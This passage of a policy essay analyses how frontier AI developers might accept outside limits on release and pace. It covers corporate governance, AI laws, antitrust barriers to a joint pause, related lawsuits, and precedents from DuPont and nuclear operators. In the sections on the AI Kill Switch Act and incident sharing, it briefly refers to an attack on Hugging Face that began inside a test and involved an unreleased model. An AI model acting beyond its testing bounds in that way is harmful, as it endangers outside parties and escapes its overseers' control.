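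The founders may be able to win such a dispute anyway. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this arrangement because investors might override the Trust. Under the 2026 share structure, thezvi writes, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This helps protect the trustees from outside investors, but not from the people who would decide whether to end a pause. The Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thezvi expects that to happen well after the point when Anthropic itself forecasts that AI will have transformed the world.

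OpenAI's formal structure looks stronger. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require those directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the committee is hardly an outside body.

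OpenAI's nonprofit board also had formal control in November 2023, when it fired Altman. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity campaigned for his return. He was back in five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The attorneys general are now the best reason to expect a different result, because OpenAI can't replace them and they don't own its shares. They can enforce the terms OpenAI agreed to, but those terms don't include a shared release rule or a limit on pace.

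### Suppliers and rivals who are also landlords

In 1945 the United States could produce most of what it needed, whereas Anthropic rents most of its computing power. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Most of its computing contracts can't be canceled, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic has to pay for the machines even when it isn't training anything, which makes a long pause much more expensive.

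Anthropic could afford a short pause, though. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brought in about $105 billion more. Even with no revenue, that would cover the next 12 months of these commitments more than three times over. If Anthropic gave up a pause after a few months, lack of money would probably not be the reason. A developer with similar contracts but less cash might have to end a pause because it ran short of money.

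Some of Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it. Google sells it computing power, owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion and develops Gemini. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, will supply up to $120.5 billion of computing power under agreements that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. These ties could make a shared rule easier to keep. Because of its stake, Google loses less when Anthropic does well. A supplier of computing power can also often tell when a customer has started a very large training run, and could refuse to serve a developer that broke the rule. But Anthropic would take a risk by letting a competitor decide whether it had broken the rule.

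### Staff, takeover and failure

Employees who care about safety make it easier for a firm to accept outside testing and shared release rules, because they can leave for a competitor. When Jan Leike quit OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," Time reports, and he joined Anthropic the same month. Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream just before Amodei's first essay. Government officials can resign too, but they usually can't take their expertise to a rival country. Staff don't always push for restraint, however. In 2023 OpenAI's employees helped defeat the board, and many of them stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

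A firm's promise is harder to rely on because the firm could be taken over or fail. Anthropic has made itself difficult to buy, since the founders' votes could block an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, an old defense against hostile takeovers, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. But in a bankruptcy, creditors would want to sell the company's models to the highest bidder. A company close to bankruptcy also has little reason to worry about retaliation next year, so it may break a shared rule now.

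### Short leads and policies a board can rewrite

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, so it could make a concession, wait for an answer and still be ahead if the answer was no. A developer that leads by a few weeks may lose first place before its competitors reply. As the models of AI races suggest, such a short lead makes it harder for a developer to hold back alone but makes a common rule more attractive.

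A board can also rewrite a company's safety policy at a single meeting, while an American president can't unilaterally take the country out of NATO. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause shows why competitors might give a written policy little weight. California's SB 53 makes such policies somewhat firmer by requiring large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, and to publish any material change with reasons within 30 days. A board can still weaken the framework, but the company must follow the existing version until it does.

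### Laws that already remove the choice

| Law | Who is bound | What is required | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Documentation; for the most capable models also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Yes, in the EU: the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
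| California SB 53 | Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports and whistleblower protection | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus audits by an independent outsider | No; auditors check compliance |
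| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Developers that choose to seek certification | Checks by private bodies that the state approves | No; a developer can release without a certificate |

Only the European law gives a regulator power over release. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not approve models in advance, so a dangerous model could be on sale before the Commission acted. A developer could also keep its newest model out of Europe and use it elsewhere.

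The American laws leave developers less choice about disclosure and, in Illinois, about outside scrutiny. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would also have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers later removed the ban. SB 813, as introduced, would have left developers' choices intact and given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits.

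The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The maximum European percentage fine equals about 11 days of revenue. If breaking a rule could put a developer several weeks ahead, even the European fine might not deter it, and the threat of losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

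### Washington as an obstacle

The companies have asked for different federal rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) calls for annual audits and a mandatory government test of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the test and recommend changes, but it could not block the model. If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI was asking the government to make rival companies accept testing, but to leave each company the final decision on release. This is much weaker than the power to block releases that Amodei requested in November.

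The Trump administration has resisted even the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that the order, a later White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement are not statutes. They have not repealed the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

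Trump has refused to slow AI development, but his administration seems more willing to consider security checks than limits on pace. In May, after Anthropic had shown what Mythos could do, the administration was reportedly considering a rule that some models would need government clearance before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the review of new drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The refusal to limit pace is a serious problem for developers who want a common limit, because only the federal government could impose one on all the American companies. If the developers arrange a limit themselves, they may violate competition law.

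The FRONTIER Act, one of two main bills in Congress on the most powerful models, would require developers to publish risk plans, report serious incidents and accept review by independent verification organizations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A sponsor's summary from November describes a version that would let stronger state laws survive, but the full text is not out yet (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). An earlier draft would have blocked some state laws for three years. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

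The AI Kill Switch Act is much stronger. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill has a large gap, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the law might not have applied to it.

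Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and their leaders have promised much closer oversight of AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, so a binding limit on the pace of AI development still needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

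### China and developers beyond the law

American law can restrict the chips that Chinese developers buy, but it can't make them follow a release rule in China. It also can't recall an open-weight model that people around the world have downloaded. European law reaches further because it covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, but a Chinese developer could avoid it by staying out of that market.

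China's government would therefore have to take part in any rule that covered everyone. But Xi Jinping called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook," Alberto reports, and *Global Times* called it an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. The accusation suits China's interests, but the plan does have democracies set their limits first and approach authoritarian governments later. In 1944, by contrast, the United States invited the Soviet Union to help negotiate the International Monetary Fund, although the Soviets never joined. A Chinese company has much less reason to accept rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have already written with the US government.

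After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help each side tell an accident from an attack, which would make a later agreement easier to check, but it does not limit what anyone builds.

Bostrom also suggests reducing the hostility by letting foreign citizens and governments buy shares in the leading companies. They would then profit if American companies succeeded, and might be less willing to run a dangerous race against them. Ideally, he would spread the votes widely too. Anthropic's structure gives new shareholders, including foreign ones, part of the profits but almost none of the kind of influence that helped win European consent after 1945.

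### Ikenberry's conditions, applied to a developer

| Condition for an institutional bargain | Position of a leading developer in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is far enough ahead to give up short-term gains | It leads by weeks, and a short delay can cost it first place | Absent |
| It expects its advantage to shrink | The lead passes between companies about once a quarter, but a company may hope that self-improving AI will make its lead permanent | Partly met |
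| It needs willing partners | It needs staff, chips, cloud services and customers, but few of them make restraint a condition | Partly met |
| The weaker parties get a voice | Some evaluators can publish criticism, but smaller rivals and foreign governments have no say in its decisions | Partly met |
| Others can see a change of policy coming and oppose it | California requires it to publish changes, though possibly after they take effect; trustees or a foundation can object, but insiders have great influence over both | Partly met |
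| Leaving is slow or expensive | It can't opt out of a law where it does business, but it can drop most voluntary promises at little cost | Partly met |
| Winning once does not bring permanent control | No agreement limits what a company could do with a decisive lead | Absent |

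## May competing developers lawfully agree on release and pace?

If a leading developer wants its competitors to slow down too, it needs either a law that binds them or an agreement with them. Congress has passed no such law, and an agreement might violate American antitrust law. The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They could probably warn each other about incidents with little legal risk, but a deal to build AI more slowly would look a lot like a cartel.

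### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." A company can violate it only by agreeing with someone else, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model faces little legal risk under it.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se. The plaintiff then doesn't have to show that the agreement harmed competition, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could easily count as an agreement to limit output, because rival companies would be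 promising each other not to build or launch anything new for a while.

A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damage it caused. The Justice Department can also prosecute the worst agreements as crimes, and the people involved can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison.

Courts do make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges had agreed to limit how many football games appeared on television. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because college sport cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some rules, though the colleges still lost. AI developers would find it harder to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, since each can sell a model without agreeing on anything with the others.

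### Four agreements in order of risk

The legally safest agreement is one to share incident data. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Reports of AI incidents are similar to that information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

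The companies would have to be careful about what else an incident report reveals. From a full account of the attack on Hugging Face, Google could have learned how capable OpenAI's unreleased model was and perhaps when it would launch. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, sharing capabilities and release timing is legally riskier than sharing technical warnings. Having a neutral body remove such details before passing reports on would lower the risk.

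Adopting a common test is only slightly riskier, because each company remains free to decide what to do about the result. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. The companies could still face legal trouble if they discussed launch plans while designing the test. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only publicly released ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. That is possible, but neither company would have been eager to show a competitor its next product anyway.

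The third agreement, a joint refusal to release a model that fails the test, does limit output. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that goes further still. When a model shows a dangerous capability, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has been dealt with and the models meet set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

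- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact. But one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court may treat it as illegal per se.

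A rule that held back only the failed model would be easier to defend than this scheme, because competitors could keep selling theirs. The companies would face a further risk if they asked others to enforce the rule. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court let a manufacturer sue after gas suppliers refused to serve customers who used its burner, which an industry association had not approved as safe. Cloud companies that jointly refused computing power to a developer without a safety certificate could face a similar claim.

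An agreement to limit the speed of development is the riskiest of the four. It withholds improvements from customers whether or not any particular model is dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled and promised to stop. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be slowing down to protect the public, but they would also be agreeing not to get ahead of each other.

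Even OpenAI's charter could raise the problem. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent, and Felstead thinks a court might then treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

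The companies also increase their risk in court as they make a pause more credible to each other. Felstead observes that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In the repeated game, developers needed quick and reliable reports of each other's breaches before they could safely hold back, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want the same reports as evidence.

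### Why a safety motive may not be enough

Members of the National Society of Professional Engineers had agreed not to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

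The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition produces better goods and services, so an industry cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It added that an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Act, because cars, drugs, aircraft parts and countless other products can cause serious harm if badly made.

Felstead considers how AI might be different. A court might be more generous to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the risks are catastrophic, widely spread, and borne mainly by people who have bought nothing from the companies. That last difference is smaller than it looks, because people who cross a badly designed bridge haven't hired the engineer either. The size of the possible harm is a better argument, because courts can make an engineering firm pay for a collapsed bridge, but no AI company could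 pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

Developers could also avoid the engineers' mistake by defending a rule as good for competition. Business customers want safe models but can't easily judge safety themselves. A trusted common test would let them compare products and give each developer a reason to compete on safety. Developers could also argue, with more difficulty, that refusing to sell models that fail would make the test more meaningful. The argument is much weaker for a limit on pace, which doesn't help anyone choose between products.

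### Lawful routes and their limits

Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. In 2000 the Department cleared an electricity research institute's plan to exchange information about cyber threats. A letter would make a common test or a release rule much safer, but the Department can later change its position, and customers and state attorneys general can still sue. According to Mondaq, such guidance can still help persuade a court. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the head of the Department's Antitrust Division left in February and that Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the post in July.

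Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge covered joint research projects by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance pay only actual damages if they lose, rather than triple damages. Joint work on testing methods could well qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't cover a pause. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow temporary, reviewable pauses after specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.

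Developers could work through a standards body with open membership and objective criteria. Since 2004, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act has given such bodies some antitrust protection, but not the companies that take part. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturers were not immune from an antitrust suit.

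Competitors may also petition the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. The Supreme Court established this protection in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but they could not privately agree to follow such a limit while Congress considered it.

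Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president, or an official acting for him, invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones. In 2025 the Trump administration used this section to bring nuclear fuel companies together.

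When Congress renewed the Act in 2018, it set most of the Act's powers to expire in September 2025 but gave Section 708 no expiry date, so developers could still use it if the other powers lapsed. The main obstacle is political, because an agreement needs the administration's support and Trump has rejected a slowdown. He might more readily approve an agreement on securing models against theft, which the companies could present as a defense measure. Even with his approval, any developer could decline to join.

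A new statute would remove the problem almost entirely. If Congress passed the speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei proposes, each company would be obeying the law. In his first essay, he had already called regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing," as quoted in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. A state could impose a similar duty on the companies its law covers, though the federal government might try to override it.

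### The dispute over a waiver

In the same essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as permission to discuss joint limits on pace. That permission would not extend to adopting the limits. The enforcement agencies can also only promise not to sue, because they have no general power to waive the Sherman Act for private plaintiffs.

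Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin giving people confidence in its safety, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The two men may not disagree about the law, since a shared limit on progress might need an exemption even though the embedded evaluators that Altman promised do not.

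Officials from both parties reacted skeptically, according to Mondaq:

- Andrew Ferguson, Trump's chairman of the FTC, thought that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that it would protect the leaders from new competitors.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work. He promised a meeting to any leading developer with a concern, and the Department was reportedly considering new guidance.
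- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

Kanter is probably right about incident reports and tests, but his answer doesn't help a company that would delay a model only if its competitors did too. Khan's point has a similar gap, because product safety laws mostly punish companies after somebody gets hurt, which is too late for the risks that worry Amodei.

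The main argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even where they would win in court, because years of litigation are expensive and only Congress can rule out private suits in advance. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law, and Felstead suggests extending it to AI risks. But Congress wrote that law to expire in 2025 and let it lapse for about six weeks before reviving it, so developers shouldn't rely on it for a permanent arrangement.

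Opponents fear that companies would use an exemption for ordinary collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse." Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the respondents.

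Guidance might come sooner than an exemption. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to cause harm. They have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he could support guidance on safety work and still oppose an exemption.

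### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI) in federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

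According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," but don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their argument is close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

Their evidence consists of public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

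The public replies are weak evidence of an agreement on speed. Musk, for example, named no policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. A court will normally dismiss a case that shows only that competitors hold similar views or behave in similar ways. Lehane's remark could matter more, because it concerns private discussions. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' messages about those discussions.

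SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. By November 16 the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. This procedural ruling, the latest reported, does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it would be illegal.

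Developers also face lawsuits for moving too fast. On November 12 a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. If the nonprofits won, the court could impose a common limit on all five companies without an agreement between them. But such an order would be extraordinary, and the companies would surely appeal.

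### How Europe compares

European competition law is similar in outline but more explicit about technology. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

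Article 101 also exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. An agreement on a common test might meet these conditions, but a general slowdown would fit them poorly because it delays technical progress and mainly protects people who aren't customers.

### A real obstacle or an excuse?

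| Agreement | Likely treatment by an American court | Most practical lawful route | Obstacle or excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share incident data | Rule of reason, with little risk | Reports through a neutral body | Mostly an excuse |
| Adopt a common test | Rule of reason, with modest risk | An open standards body | Mostly an excuse |
| Refuse to release a model that fails | Uncertain, and possibly illegal per se | Separate adoption of a public standard, with a business review letter for anything joint | A real obstacle that companies can reduce |
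| Limit the speed of development | Possibly illegal per se, and hard to defend otherwise | A statute | A real obstacle |

Antitrust law is a weak excuse for a company not to share incident data, because its competitors already share such information through the Frontier Model Forum. The company can reasonably ask for guidance on a common test, but it doesn't have to wait for Congress.

Outsiders can judge how serious a company's legal worry about a joint release rule is by checking whether it has asked for a business review letter. Woodward has publicly offered a meeting, and a company that never accepts probably has other reasons for hesitating. A company could also promise on its own to withhold any model that fails a published test. That promise wouldn't bind competitors, but it would need no legal permission.

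Antitrust law gives companies a good reason not to sign a private agreement on pace, but no reason to oppose a statute that would limit them all or to rule out delaying models on their own. Anthropic has asked for such a statute and delayed its next model while waiting for one.

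## When have dominant firms in other industries accepted outside limits?

Other companies asked for rules that would restrict their own products before Anthropic did. DuPont supported limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer while it was the world's largest producer of them. American nuclear operators have inspected each other's plants since the accident at Three Mile Island. Chemical companies adopted a common safety code after the disaster at Bhopal, but although they promised a great deal, the code seems to have achieved little.

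### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. By 1985 it had 50% of the American market and 27% of the world market (Smith, 1998). Its scale gave it a cost advantage that rivals could not easily match, so it was dominant in a way that no AI developer is today, although CFCs made up only 2% of its sales.

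In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont considered the theory unproven and paid for research. It also promised to stop producing CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health, which left DuPont to decide what evidence was reputable. AI developers' safety frameworks have the same weakness when the developer judges for itself whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

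Consumers and regulators turned against CFCs faster than DuPont did. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its aerosols in 1975, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European governments rejected the American approach, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped found an industry alliance to resist them. It argued that any further controls should be international. New studies then predicted much less ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

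British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would deplete ozone significantly in almost every scenario they tested, and in September the company endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by the end of the century.

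In February 1988, DuPont still would not stop making CFCs, and it told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. In March, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would phase out production entirely. It told its shareholders that it was still producing some CFCs in 1995 at the US government's request.

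### Why did DuPont change its position?

DuPont attributed its March 1988 decision to the science, and the timing supports that explanation. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are skeptical, because DuPont's managers had already concluded in 1986 that the company's future lay in substitutes. The science explains DuPont's change of position in 1986 less well, because researchers still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole. DuPont did, however, have new data showing that CFC use was growing again.

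Fear of regulation better explains why the industry accepted limits in 1986. The head of the industry alliance and one of DuPont's own scientists both thought strict American limits were inevitable unless the industry acted. An international agreement would probably be milder than the 85% cut EPA officials were calling for, and it would also bind the European companies that had gained from the aerosol ban.

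DuPont could also expect to make more money. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the engineering skill and capital to make them. But DuPont had known about possible substitutes for years and had dropped them because customers wouldn't pay more while cheap CFCs were available. It needed a law to create the market, so profit alone can't explain why it waited until 1986. Smith found that DuPont's research spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, didn't reach the company's average until 1988, after governments had signed the Protocol.

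The most convincing account combines all three. Expected regulation made the substitutes profitable and explains most of the change in 1986, and the new evidence explains why DuPont moved so fast in 1988. The plan didn't work perfectly for DuPont, because electronics companies found ways to do without CFC-like chemicals, and Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they couldn't compete in the new markets.

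An AI company would find it harder to do what DuPont did. If the law slowed Anthropic's next model, Anthropic would have no other, more profitable product that customers would have to buy instead. AI is also its whole business, while CFCs were 2% of DuPont's sales. Google is in a somewhat better position because it earns most of its money outside AI.

### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

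In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Later that year the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law required it. The utilities fund and run it. According to a report published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies.

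INPO combines several kinds of pressure:

1. Inspection: teams that include staff from other utilities examine each site every 24 months. An inspection takes five to six weeks, according to the Oil & Gas Journal.
2. Grades: INPO gives each plant a confidential grade from 1, the best, to 5.
3. Peer pressure: chief executives learn at private meetings how each other's plants have done. An executive with a bad grade has to face the people who would suffer most from another accident.
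4. Insurance: the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
5. The regulator: the NRC can shut a plant down or revoke its license. Most plants get the equivalent of at least three full-time NRC inspectors, according to StoneTurn, a report on safety in the nuclear industry.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the best-known account of this system and considers it a surprising success. The utilities were hostages because the public and regulators would blame all of them for an accident at any one plant. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, puts more weight on money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners help pay for a serious accident at any plant, which he calls a "suicide pact." That seems exaggerated, since in 1979 the law capped each reactor's share at $5 million per accident. Losing permission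 to operate would have cost a utility far more.

The system's record also suggests that peer pressure needed a regulator's backing. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and its top executives left. Rees describes the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet," as quoted in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

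It is difficult to tell how much of the improvement in nuclear safety is due to INPO. Jeff Place of INPO calls the industry's progress remarkable but gives the utilities most of the credit (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). The NRC was also tightening its rules after 1979, and outsiders can't compare INPO's grades with later accidents because the grades are confidential. The system has failed badly at least once. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that enforcement had weakened after a Republican Congress attacked it in the 1990s.

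After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists some of the obstacles to copying it. Only 26 utilities ran all the American reactors, but drilling involved many more companies, with more varied technology and trade secrets to protect. AI has even fewer leading companies than nuclear power had, which should help. But they compete directly, unlike most utilities. An engineer who inspected another utility's plant could rarely use what he saw to take its customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic might learn how to train a better model.

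### Responsible Care

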